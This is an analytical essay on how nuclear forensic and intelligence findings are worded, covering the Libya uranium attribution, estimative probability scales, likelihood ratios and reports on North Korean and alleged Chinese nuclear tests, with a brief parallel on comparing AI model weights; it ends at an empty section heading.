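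Elimination is a normal method in nuclear forensics, but it works only if the list of possible sources is complete. Suppose that, before the tests, analysts saw a 60 percent chance that the uranium came from a country whose samples they held, a 30 percent chance that it came from North Korea, and a 10 percent chance that it came from an unlisted source. If the tests excluded every country with a sample, the chance for North Korea would rise to 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. To reach 90 percent, the analysts would have had to start with only about a 3 percent chance of an unlisted source, a figure that laboratory tests could not provide.

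The exclusions may also have been unreliable. The analysts reportedly compared levels of uranium-234, a rare isotope, and Wolfsthal (2005) pointed out in *Not So Fast* that these levels can vary greatly within one mine or even one piece of ore. If the tests had a one in ten chance of wrongly excluding the true source, the 75 percent in the example would fall to 65 percent.

The Washington Post gave a different scientific basis for the claim on the same day. *North Korea Sold UF6 to Libya* (Lewis, 2005) notes that the Post's report relied on traces of plutonium on the containers that matched plutonium from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. A second Post story, quoted in freekorea.us' *Libya Uranium Story Update*, reported that the IAEA had sampled the same container at the same time and found no plutonium. It also reported that the United States had not shared its plutonium results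 with the agency. The IAEA's result does not disprove the American one, since traces can be patchy. But even a perfect match would only connect the container with North Korea. Someone could have filled it elsewhere, or it could have picked up the plutonium from other equipment.

The phrase "from North Korea" also left unclear what North Korea had allegedly done. It might have mined the uranium, converted it into hexafluoride, sold it to Khan's network or knowingly supplied Libya. These claims need different evidence, and the last is the most serious. If there was a 90 percent chance that the uranium originated in North Korea, and a 50 percent chance that North Korea, if it was the source, knew Libya was the buyer, then the chance that it knowingly supplied Libya was 45 percent.

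The White House used the finding in diplomacy almost immediately. Sanger and Broad (2005), in *U.S. Asks China to Increase Pressure on North Korea*, reported that President Bush had sent an adviser, Michael Green, to Beijing with a letter urging China to press North Korea harder. In March, Linzer (2005), in *U.S. Misled Allies About Nuclear Export*, reported that American officials had told Asian allies that North Korea exported the material to Libya. But according to two officials with detailed knowledge, the intelligence was that North Korea had supplied the material to Pakistan, which then sold it to Libya.

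The story caused an uproar in South Korea. The US government denied misleading anyone, and its embassy in Seoul, in a statement quoted in freekorea.us' *The Pakistan Connection*, said it had given allies an assessment of the "most likely source" of material that reached Libya through Khan. A South Korean official gave the Los Angeles Times a third account in *'Intelligence Fiasco' Stirs Up the Korean Peninsula* (2005). The official said that Green had mentioned Pakistan's role but exaggerated North Korea's guilt, and that there was no evidence that North Korea knew anything about Libya. The public record does not establish which account of the briefings is right. All three concern who sold what to whom, and measuring uranium-234 could not have shown that.

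Libya had also handed over the network's financial ledgers. *Using Clues From Libya To Study a Nuclear Mystery* (Sanger and Broad, 2005) reported that American officials contended that one large payment went to North Korea. Financial records can link a buyer to a seller, which isotopes can't, but officials still had to presume what the payment was for.

Commentators also changed the meaning of the 90 percent figure as they repeated it. The Heritage Foundation's *Korean Nuke Games* applied it to the conclusion that the uranium had not come from Khan's network. The official had been talking about North Korea as the origin, and Libya itself had named the network as its supplier.

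By its 2011 report, the IAEA had traced all three cylinders through North Korea on their way to Libya. It could not confirm where the uranium originated, but judged it "very likely" that the contents of the large cylinder came from North Korea and that the contents of the two small ones did not. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report*, noted that the agency had never addressed the question so directly.

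The unnamed official was therefore probably right about where most of the uranium came from, although the reasoning made public in 2005 did not justify the 90 percent figure. The small cylinders support Wolfsthal's caution, because they had been in North Korea but their contents apparently came from elsewhere. The 2011 report still describes Libya as buying from the smuggling network, so it does not establish that North Korea knowingly supplied Libya.

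### Can the line hold in practice?

Mayer and Glaser call the boundary between forensics and attribution "blurry". A laboratory plans its tests partly on circumstantial information, so investigators' existing suspicions can influence what it looks for. Some findings also leave only one plausible culprit. Only the Soviet Union built RBMK reactors, so a chemist who called the Munich plutonium consistent with one had in effect named a country.

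Officials sometimes combine a technical finding and a legal judgment in one sentence. In May 2011, the IAEA's Director General reported that a building destroyed in Syria was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board of Governors formally found Syria in breach of its obligations on 9 June, according to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2011), but the May report had already made the agency's view clear to most readers.

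Careful wording also doesn't determine how a government uses a finding. Even if the Oak Ridge result had been worded as "consistent with North Korean origin", a president's envoy would still have delivered it to Beijing during a dispute over North Korea's weapons, and the Chinese government would have understood it as an accusation.

These are good reasons not to expect too much from the distinction, but it is still useful when part of a claim turns out to be wrong. The claim about the uranium's origin held up fairly well, while the claim that North Korea had exported it to Libya was challenged within weeks. Because officials had presented the two as one claim, doubts about the export also damaged confidence in the laboratory work. If officials had separated them, the White House could have corrected the second and kept the first. Readers would also have known to ask the scientists about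 the isotopes and the intelligence agencies about the export.

Laboratory staff can maintain this distinction and still use intelligence to choose their tests, provided that their report identifies which conclusions depend on that intelligence. Otherwise an attribution group may count the same intelligence twice, once in the laboratory's finding and again as independent support for it.

### The same statements about an AI model

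The four kinds of statement also apply to AI models. In a hypothetical case, Company A releases the weights of a model. A year later, Company B releases a model of the same size and design and says it trained its model from scratch. A technical office compares the two files.

| Statement | Example for Company B's model | Who could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: what the weights show | The correlation between corresponding weights in the two models is 0.97 | Anyone with both files |
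| Interpretation: how the model was probably made | The models very probably share an ancestor, and B's model may be a further-trained version of A's | Analysts who have tested the method on models with known histories |
| Attribution: who made it and what they knew | Company B's engineers started from A's weights and knew where the weights came from | Investigators with training records, messages or witnesses |
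| Judgment that a rule was broken | Company B violated the licence on A's model | A court or regulator |

The correlation of 0.97 does not establish that B copied A. Both companies might have started from a third model, and the comparison alone may not show which model came first. The office should also report which other models it checked. If it compared B's model with 40 released models and found A's to be the closest, it would have ruled out at most the other 39. The comparison would leave out models with private weights, just as the American collection lacked North Korean uranium.

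Attribution would need evidence from outside the file. Company B might have bought the model from a contractor who claimed to have trained it from scratch. An accusation that B's managers had lied could then be false even though the finding about the weights was correct. Distillation makes it even harder to establish what a company knew, because it might buy training data without knowing that the supplier had generated it with a rival's model.

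Whether B broke a rule depends on the terms that applied. If A's licence allowed further training, B might have done nothing wrong except describe its model inaccurately. If the licence required B to credit A, leaving out the credit might be a breach even though the training was allowed.

An analyst can learn even less about training compute from the weights. Counting them might give 400 billion, but this measures only the model's size. The background section's estimate of 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP is an interpretation, because it depends on assumptions about how the developer trained the model. Attribution would establish which company ran the training and whether its staff knew the total compute. Any breach of the EU's rules would be a failure to notify the Commission, so a regulator would also need to know what the company had reported.

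A company that suspects a rival may measure the rival's model, interpret the result and publish the accusation itself, with no separate body to combine the evidence. In its report, the company can still state the correlation, the likely explanations and the allegation about the rival's conduct separately, with evidence for each. An outside laboratory could then check the correlation and the explanations without endorsing the allegation.

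## Words for probability and levels of confidence

Analysts who have separated a finding from an accusation still have to state how sure they are of each. Intelligence agencies use a fixed list of probability words and a separate grade for the evidence. Many forensic scientists instead state how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. Both groups use words like "probable", but with different meanings, which can easily mislead a minister who reads both kinds of report.

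### Kent's odds table

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote in a formal estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes the confusion that followed. Kent belonged to the board that had agreed on the wording. When a senior State Department official asked what odds the board had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official and his colleagues had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

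Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take 12. "Chances about even" covered 40 to 60 percent, "probably not" 20 to 40 percent, and "almost certainly not" 2 to 12 percent. They had cut the list from eleven phrases because intelligence was rarely good enough to justify such fine distinctions, and the words could not have conveyed them to readers.

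They reserved "possible" and its synonyms, including "may", for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. They also ruled out adding adjectives to these words, because "serious possibility" implies odds without stating them. Under the first rule, the technical office in the background section should not have written that a model "may exceed the threshold", because it had enough information to estimate the chance.

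Kent also saw that a correct word could mislead. A 30 percent chance of something dangerous is important, but "improbable" makes it sound negligible, so Kent advised using a few more words. Combining two expressions of doubt, as in "we believe it likely", could also mislead. If each means 75 percent, a literal reader could multiply them and get 56 percent.

Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the chart or laughed at it. He called his main opponents "poets" because they thought fixed definitions gave language a false precision. He conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

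### The American and British scales

US intelligence agencies now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for government analysts, and appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

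| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
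| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Both scales remain in force. ODNI still lists Directive 203, which has had technical amendments since 2015, in its *Intelligence Community Directives*, although all the agencies' policies are under review, according to a notice there. PHIA has posted no update since March 2025.

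The American and British scales look alike but can use different words for the same probability. An American analyst would call a 42 percent chance "unlikely" and a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and a minister would probably react differently to the two phrases. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, including one at 50 percent, so British analysts have no standard term for an even chance.

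PHIA prefers words to exact percentages because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure like 55 percent would look too precise. The drawback is that one word can cover quite different probabilities. An American analyst would call both 57 percent and 79 percent "likely", though the odds are about 4 to 3 for the first and nearly 4 to 1 for the second.

Analysts may also ignore the scale. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief recalled that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the Directive 203 framework. Most analysts wrote "likely" or "unlikely". Both words are on the American scale, so a reader who consults the table may attach percentages to them that the writer did not intend.

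### What a confidence level adds

Directive 203 also covers confidence, meaning the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, but it does not define high, moderate or low confidence. American estimates give their own definitions. Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) reproduces those in the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme.

| Confidence level | Meaning in the 2007 estimate |
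|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the nature of the question allows a solid judgment. The judgment could still be wrong. |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and from credible sources, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. |
| Low | The information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or there are serious concerns about the sources. |

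British analysts use the same three grades. They consider the information available, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex or changeable the situation is. They then add a statement that explains what remains uncertain, how that affects the judgment and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence.

Probability and confidence need separate scales because an analyst can give the same probability with high or low confidence. If someone has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair, an analyst can put the chance of heads at 50 percent with high confidence. A second coin is bent and lands on one side 90 percent of the time, but the analyst has never seen it and does not know which side that is. The analyst would again put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 percent, but with low confidence.

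Suppose each coin is tossed once and lands on heads. The fair coin still has a 50 percent chance of heads on its next toss. The bent coin now has a 90 percent chance of being the kind that favours heads, so its chance of heads on the next toss rises to 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). One toss has moved the low-confidence estimate by 32 points and left the high-confidence estimate unchanged.

The two coins were, however, equally good for a bet on the first toss. Confidence matters to someone who can wait, investigate further or reverse a decision. A minister who has to act tonight should rely mainly on the probability. If the decision can wait a week, low confidence is a reason to ask what the analysts could learn in that time.

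Directive 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule stems from complaints by senior officials who found the combination confusing, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University written in 2019 and released in 2024. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts in 2013 to separate the two in the most important reports, and ODNI added the rule to the directive in 2015.

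The 2007 estimate on Iran, written before the rule, expressed "low confidence that Iran probably has imported at least some weapons-usable fissile material". A hurried reader could think that "low confidence" cancels "probably". An analyst today might write: "Iran has probably imported some weapons-usable fissile material. We have low confidence in this judgment because our reports are few and uncorroborated."

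The estimate's most famous judgment, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, was given with "high confidence" but no probability. As defined, high confidence does not mean that the halt was nearly certain, although most readers would take it that way. An analyst can also have high confidence in a 50 percent chance, as with the fair coin. A footnote limited the judgment to weapons design and covert uranium work and excluded Iran's declared enrichment. Treverton notes that this footnote was overlooked in the public argument that followed.

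### Does confidence hide a probability?

Some critics doubt that confidence is separate from probability. Lewis (2008), in *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, asked how evidence that deserves low confidence could show that something was probable. He suspected that such language mainly let officials disregard the estimate.

An analyst with weak evidence about one case may, however, know something useful about similar cases. If seven out of ten comparable programmes had imported fissile material, an analyst with almost no evidence about Iran could still reasonably start from a 70 percent chance that Iran had too, and so report "probably, with low confidence".

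Lewis's objection is much stronger when the probability is close to 0 or 100 percent. The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical for an analyst to be almost certain that Sylvania will invade Freedonia tomorrow but have low confidence in that judgment. Suppose the warning comes from a single source with a 40 percent chance of being a fabricator. If the source is honest, the invasion is certain, and if not, the chance is even. The overall chance is 0.6 × 100 percent plus 0.4 × 50 percent, or 80 percent. Doubts about the source have already lowered the probability, so the analyst cannot call the invasion almost certain.

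More broadly, the paper criticizes the use of the same factors to determine both the probability and the confidence level. Agencies also use different criteria for confidence. All emphasize the quality of the sources, but some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seem to end up with "moderate" confidence, which is of little use to readers.

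Instead of "likely, with low confidence", an analyst could give a range of probabilities, such as "between 40 and 85 percent". This shows more clearly how far the estimate might move, but it does not explain what is wrong with the evidence. A wide range could come from two good sources that contradict each other or from having no sources, and a minister would respond differently to each.

Jackisch (2026), in *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, proposes using confidence to calculate a single probability. Jackisch works in the methodology lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The analyst starts with the base rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable cases, and confidence determines how far to move from it toward the analyst's own estimate for the case. Suppose the base rate is 20 percent and the analyst's own estimate is 80 percent. With a simple weighted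 average, an analyst whose confidence justified giving that estimate a weight of three quarters would report 65 percent, and one whose confidence justified a weight of one quarter would report 35 percent.

Making the confidence level part of the probability prevents a reader from ignoring it. But the reader can no longer tell whether 35 percent reflects thorough evidence or a guess close to the base rate. A short explanation of the evidence would solve this and be more useful than the grade alone. A minister can work out what to ask for next from "one uncorroborated source" but not from "low confidence".

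### The likelihood ratio

A forensic scientist often has no basis for saying how probable it is that a suspect, a factory or a country was the source of a sample, because that depends on other evidence the scientist may never see. The scientist can instead estimate how much better one explanation accounts for the laboratory results than another. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends this approach. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), ENFSI is working to introduce it in nearly sixty laboratories, and the Dutch institute has used it throughout since 2010.

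Doyle and van der Peijl (2020), in *FIRMS Guidance for the Forensic Interpretation of Isotope Ratio Data*, apply it to isotopes, with examples that include twine, ivory and illicit substances. To judge whether two samples came from the same batch, the scientist calculates a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the samples share a batch ÷ probability of the evidence if they do not

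Suppose that pairs of samples from the same batch virtually always have isotopes as similar as these, while only 1 in 1,000 pairs from different batches do. The likelihood ratio is then about 1,000. A ratio of 1 favours neither explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours the alternative.

To get from the ratio to a probability, an analyst also needs the prior odds, which are the odds before considering the laboratory evidence:

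Posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

If 501 plants could have made a seized sample and all are equally plausible, the prior odds for any one of them, Plant X, are 1 to 500. If the laboratory then finds a match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the posterior odds are 1,000 × 1/500, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67 percent. The probability is this low because each of the 500 other plants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by coincidence, so the expected number of false matches is 0.5, compared with one true source.

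Now suppose investigators had already narrowed the list to Plant X and one other plant, with no reason to favor either. The prior odds are even, so the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9 percent. The laboratory result is the same in both cases, but on the American scale Plant X is only the "likely" source in the first, while in the second the probability is above the scale's top figure of 99 percent.

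When there are 501 candidates, the chance that the sample came from somewhere else is one in three. Treating the 1 in 1,000 as that chance is a common mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, advises experts to warn readers explicitly that strong support for an explanation does not mean the explanation is more likely to be true than the alternative.

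In a trial, the judge or jury supplies the prior odds. Doyle and van der Peijl argue that an expert who states the probability of the hypothesis itself has taken over the job of the judge or jury. In a nuclear case, a laboratory could report the likelihood ratio, and an attribution group with access to intelligence could supply the prior odds and calculate a probability.

The ratio depends on the alternative. A match might have a ratio of 1,000 if the alternative is a randomly chosen plant, but only 2 if the alternative is a sister plant that uses the same ore and process. The Regulator cautions that an alternative that simply denies the allegation tends to maximize the ratio. A report that gives a ratio without naming both explanations is therefore incomplete.

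Analysts can multiply ratios from separate findings only if the findings are independent. Two independent findings with ratios of 10 and 20 give a combined ratio of 200. Multiplying the ratios for related findings, such as the shares of uranium-235 and uranium-238 in Livermore's samples, would overstate the evidence.

The method's main weakness is that estimating how often unrelated samples match requires many such samples, which nuclear laboratories often lack. The Regulator allows experts to report a calculated figure when they have good data, an order of magnitude when the data are limited, and only words when they rely on experience. Without a relevant, high-quality data set, a single observation is unlikely to justify a ratio above 1,000, so the figure in the example is optimistic.

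### Putting the ratio into words

ENFSI does not appear to require its members to use the same words. Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) explain in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* that ENFSI's guideline mentions the possibility of defining a verbal scale, which should be the same throughout an institution. The Dutch institute uses phrases such as "much more probable", while Doyle and van der Peijl suggest a range from weak to very strong support. The Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, which cites ENFSI's guideline, gives a complete scale.

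| Likelihood ratio | How the expert describes the observations if explanation A rather than B were true |
|---|---|
| About 1 to 3 | No more probable |
| About 3 to 10 | Slightly more probable |
| About 10 to 100 | More probable |
| About 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable |
| About 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable |

An expert should show the whole scale in the report so that readers can see where the conclusion falls on it. Readers should not convert the words into a number, since the expert may have chosen them from experience alone.

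These phrases are easily confused with the vocabulary of intelligence reports. Suppose the likelihood ratio for Plant X were 50 and there were still 501 equally likely candidates. The laboratory could correctly report that its observations were "more probable" if the sample came from Plant X than if it came from another plant. But the posterior odds would be only 50 × 1/500, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 percent. An American intelligence analyst would have to call Plant X a "very unlikely" source, while a minister who saw only the laboratory's phrase might think it was the probable one.

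### When "consistent with" is misleading

Nuclear laboratories regularly describe a sample as "consistent with" a source, but forensic guides discourage the phrase. Doyle and van der Peijl call opinions worded this way misleading and say that "cannot exclude" can be too. The Regulator lists "consistent with" as a phrase to avoid when a suspect has given no account of events, because the findings may be just as consistent with an explanation nobody has put forward.

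Suppose that 90 percent of samples from Plant X contain a certain pattern of impurities, and a seized sample contains it too. The finding is consistent with Plant X. If 90 percent of samples from all other plants also contain the pattern, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the finding does not favor Plant X over the others. If only 0.09 percent of them do, the ratio is 1,000 and the finding is strong evidence for Plant X.

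A sample can be "consistent with" Plant X even when the pattern found in it makes Plant X a less likely source. If 10 percent of Plant X's samples contain the pattern but 50 percent of other plants' samples do, the likelihood ratio is 0.2.

The same problem affected the reasoning about Libya's uranium. In the earlier illustration, North Korea and an unlisted source fitted the test results equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1 and the odds stayed at 3 to 1 in favour of North Korea.

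"Cannot rule out" can also be misread because intelligence analysts give it their own meaning. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, it referred to an event that was unlikely but serious enough to mention. In a laboratory report, "cannot exclude" does not indicate how likely a source is, and that source might be the most likely one.

"Consistent with" is still correct when a laboratory means only that it has not excluded a source. This is often all the laboratory can report in the first days of a case, when investigators need leads, or when it lacks the data to estimate a ratio. The Regulator permits experts to offer possible explanations at this stage if they make clear that they are not assessing the strength of the evidence.

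"Inconsistent with" is usually far more informative than "consistent with". One reliable mismatch can eliminate a source, as when the isotopes in the Munich plutonium ruled out Western light-water reactors, but many matches may still leave several candidates. A laboratory can therefore make "consistent with" much more useful by also stating which sources it has excluded. It could write, "The impurities are consistent with Plants X, Y and Z and exclude the other nine plants in our collection. We cannot say which of the three is the most likely source, and we have no samples from plants outside the collection."

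## How suspected nuclear tests were reported: North Korea and China

Governments and the CTBTO have used the same vocabulary to report suspected nuclear tests, with mixed results. North Korea announced all six of its tests between 2006 and 2017, so analysts mainly had to check whether the announcements were true. The United States accuses China of conducting a test in June 2020, but China denies it, and the only public technical evidence is a very weak seismic signal.

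### "Confirms" and "probably"

North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, was small enough to have been faked with conventional explosives. Seismic readings suggested a yield equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the US military was planning a conventional blast of almost 600 tons. North Korea could have moved 500 tons of explosives in 20 truckloads of 25 tons each.

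Air samples showed that the explosion was nuclear. Early reports mentioned only radioactivity "consistent with" a nuclear weapon. On 16 October, ODNI announced that debris collected two days after the explosion "confirms" a nuclear test, with a yield of "less than a kiloton". The stronger verb was justified because conventional explosives do not produce fission products. Giving the yield as an upper limit was also sound, since it covered all the estimates, some of which were as low as 200 tons. About two weeks after the test, the CTBTO's station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of xenon-133.

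The second test, on 25 May 2009, was larger and so harder to fake, but the official wording was weaker than for the first. Three weeks later, ODNI said only that North Korea "probably conducted an underground nuclear explosion" of "approximately a few kilotons" and that analysis was continuing, without explaining why it said "probably".

The word surprised some people, according to Pollack (2009) in *Did North Korea Test a Nuke?* Pollack guessed at two reasons for its use. Intelligence analysts routinely use such words because nothing is completely certain, and nobody had detected the usual radioactive traces. Without those traces, a hoax with conventional explosives remained possible, but Pollack thought people would have noticed North Korea hauling 2,000 tons of TNT up a mountain. Experts at a scientific meeting in Vienna had also considered the possibility of a hoax and largely dismissed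 it.

The missing debris should have made little difference to analysts' confidence. Suppose they were 99 percent sure of a nuclear test before they looked for xenon, and that half of all deep nuclear tests release too little to detect, while conventional explosions release none. Finding no xenon would halve the odds of a nuclear test from 99:1 to 49.5:1, or 98 percent. That is "almost certain" on today's American scale, where "probably" means 55 to 80 percent and so implies at least a one in five chance of a hoax.

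ODNI may have had other reasons for doubt. If its only reason was that it had found no debris, it could have written, "The explosion was almost certainly nuclear. We have found no radioactive debris, but a deep test may not release any."

After the third test, on 12 February 2013, ODNI again used "probably" and put the yield at "approximately several kilotons", according to Global News' *US intelligence says NKorea nuke test yielded explosion of 'several kilotons'*. It issued the statement on the day of the test, when the search for debris had barely begun. In 2009, it had used "probably" after three weeks without any sign of debris, so readers could not tell from the word alone whether a search had found nothing or had only just started.

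In April 2013 the CTBTO reported that its station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, had detected two xenon isotopes 55 days after the explosion. By then only about 1 in 1,400 of the original xenon-133 atoms would remain, compared with about 1 in 25 of the slower-decaying xenon-131m. The ratio between the two therefore changes with time since fission, and the measured ratio indicated fission more than 50 days earlier.

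The CTBTO said that the xenon could be attributed to the test. This cautious wording suited the evidence, because reactors also release xenon. But the date closely matched that of the test, and the CTBTO knew of no other release that would explain the readings. The gas arrived too late to show whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium.

### The hydrogen bomb claims

In January 2016, North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion and is usually far more powerful than a simple fission bomb. The White House replied that its initial analysis was "not consistent with" a successful hydrogen bomb test. This cast doubt on the claimed type of bomb but did not dispute that North Korea had tested a nuclear device. The word "successful" left open the possibility that a hydrogen bomb had failed. Someone who saw only a headline could easily have concluded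 that North Korea had not tested a nuclear device at all.

The CTBTO was more careful about inferring a nuclear test from an explosion. It reported an unusual seismic event and said what the event would mean if confirmed as nuclear.

North Korea tested a larger device in September 2016 and, on 3 September 2017, a much larger one that it again claimed was a hydrogen bomb. American officials told The Diplomat (*US Intelligence*) that the 2017 explosion had a yield of 140 kilotons and involved an "advanced nuclear device". By this they meant either a two-stage hydrogen bomb or a boosted fission bomb, which uses a little fusion to increase its power. Naming both possibilities was more informative than the phrase "not consistent with" had been in 2016.

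More than 100 CTBTO facilities recorded the 2017 explosion within hours, according to the CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). Seismic data could not show which type of bomb it was. The United States and Japan sent aircraft to look for debris that might show the type, but it was unclear whether any debris had escaped.

### Why yields are approximate

Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude, which measures ground motion on a logarithmic scale. A common formula for nuclear explosions in hard, stable rock is:

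mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10 Y

Here mb is the magnitude calculated from compressional waves and Y is the yield in kilotons. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((mb − 4.45)/0.75). For the 2009 test, which had a magnitude of 4.5, this is 10^0.067, or about 1.2 kilotons.

| Test | CTBTO magnitude | Yield from the formula | Estimates at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 kilotons | US: less than 1 |
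| May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kilotons | US: "a few" |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kilotons | US: "several"; South Korea: 6 to 7 |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kilotons | South Korea: about 6 |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons | South Korea: about 10 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kilotons | US: 140; NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute: 120; Japan: 70; South Korea: 50 |

An increase of 0.1 in magnitude raises the estimated yield by 36 percent, and monitoring agencies often disagree about the magnitude by more than 0.1.

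The constant 4.45 depends on the geology. Hot or fractured rock absorbs more of the energy, so the same bomb produces a lower magnitude. If the right constant for North Korea's site were 4.15, the estimated yield of the 2009 test would rise from 1.2 to 2.9 kilotons. A deeper explosion also produces weaker waves, because the weight of the rock above restrains it. If deep burial had lowered the magnitude by a further 0.2, the yield would have been about 5.4 kilotons.

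A magnitude of 4.5 could therefore mean a yield of about 1 to 5 kilotons, so "a few kilotons" is a fair description. Reporting "1 to 5 kilotons, depending mainly on depth and rock type" would have been just as honest and much clearer, because there is no exact line between "a few" and "several".

Estimates of the yield of North Korea's 2017 test were just as uncertain. The Diplomat found that independent researchers' estimates ranged from about 60 to more than 500 kilotons, depending on the seismic data they used and the depth they assumed. The American figure of 140 kilotons came without a margin of error, so it looked far more precise than it was.

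Comparisons between tests at the same site are more reliable because the geology is similar and most of the error cancels out. The last two tests differed by 1.0 in magnitude, which implies that the 2017 explosion was about 20 times as powerful as the one before, if the depths were also similar.

### The American allegation against China

Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China without hedging, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "China conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020" (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). A yield-producing test sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction. DiNanno added that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb inside a large cavity to muffle the seismic waves.

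The U.S. accusation that China had conducted a nuclear test was much stronger than its earlier claim. In 2019, the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018, but it did not conclude that China had violated the test ban (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, then cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Lop Nur test site. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported his first account, and *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (Associated Press, 2026) covered a second one six days later. Yeaw repeated the accusation in April in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*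 (Yeaw, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | American wording | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | China "conducted" a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 | A nuclear explosion, stated as fact |
| 17 February | "Very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" | An explosion, almost certainly |
| 23 February | "A probable explosion" | An explosion, probably |
| 29 April | China "has even conducted yield-producing nuclear tests" | Nuclear explosions, stated as fact |

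Yeaw's wording was most cautious about the seismic data, and even there it addressed only whether an explosion had occurred. A "probable explosion" cannot by itself support the claim that China definitely conducted a nuclear test, because the United States would need other evidence that the explosion was nuclear.

The US government may have evidence beyond the seismic readings. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban?* cites a Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies believe China has carried out a series of very small nuclear tests. But Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the government had any such evidence. *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* lists evidence that might exist, including intercepted conversations, photographs of a containment vessel and radioactive traces collected by aircraft. US officials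 have not said that they have any of these for the 2020 event.

### Two statements from the CTBTO

The CTBTO responded on the day of DiNanno's speech. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The CTBTO (2026) reported that on 22 June 2020 it had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analyses had not changed that finding.

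Eleven days later, after Yeaw had given a precise time, Floyd said in a second statement that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from these data alone.

The 6 February statement described the network as capable of "detecting" explosions above 500 tonnes. The second statement, on 17 February, also changed "detecting" to "identifying". OTA, a former research office of the US Congress, treated these as separate tasks in its study of seismic monitoring. A station detects a signal by distinguishing it from background noise, and analysts identify the signal by working out what caused it. The 2020 events were large enough to be detected but too small to be identified.

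Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the CTBTO did not mention the two events at first. One possible explanation is that the CTBTO was answering a narrower question in its first statement, about tests "with yields in the hundreds of tonnes", in which case both that statement and the later one could be true.

The first statement was still badly worded. If the CTBTO could not tell what had caused the two events, it could not rule out a small nuclear explosion, so the events *were* consistent with one. The CTBTO could accurately have said, "We identified no nuclear explosion."

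Even specialists confused the two events with the tests under discussion. Osugi writes that Floyd described the events as in the hundreds of tonnes, but Floyd used that phrase for the tests and said the events were far below 500 tonnes.

### What independent seismologists concluded

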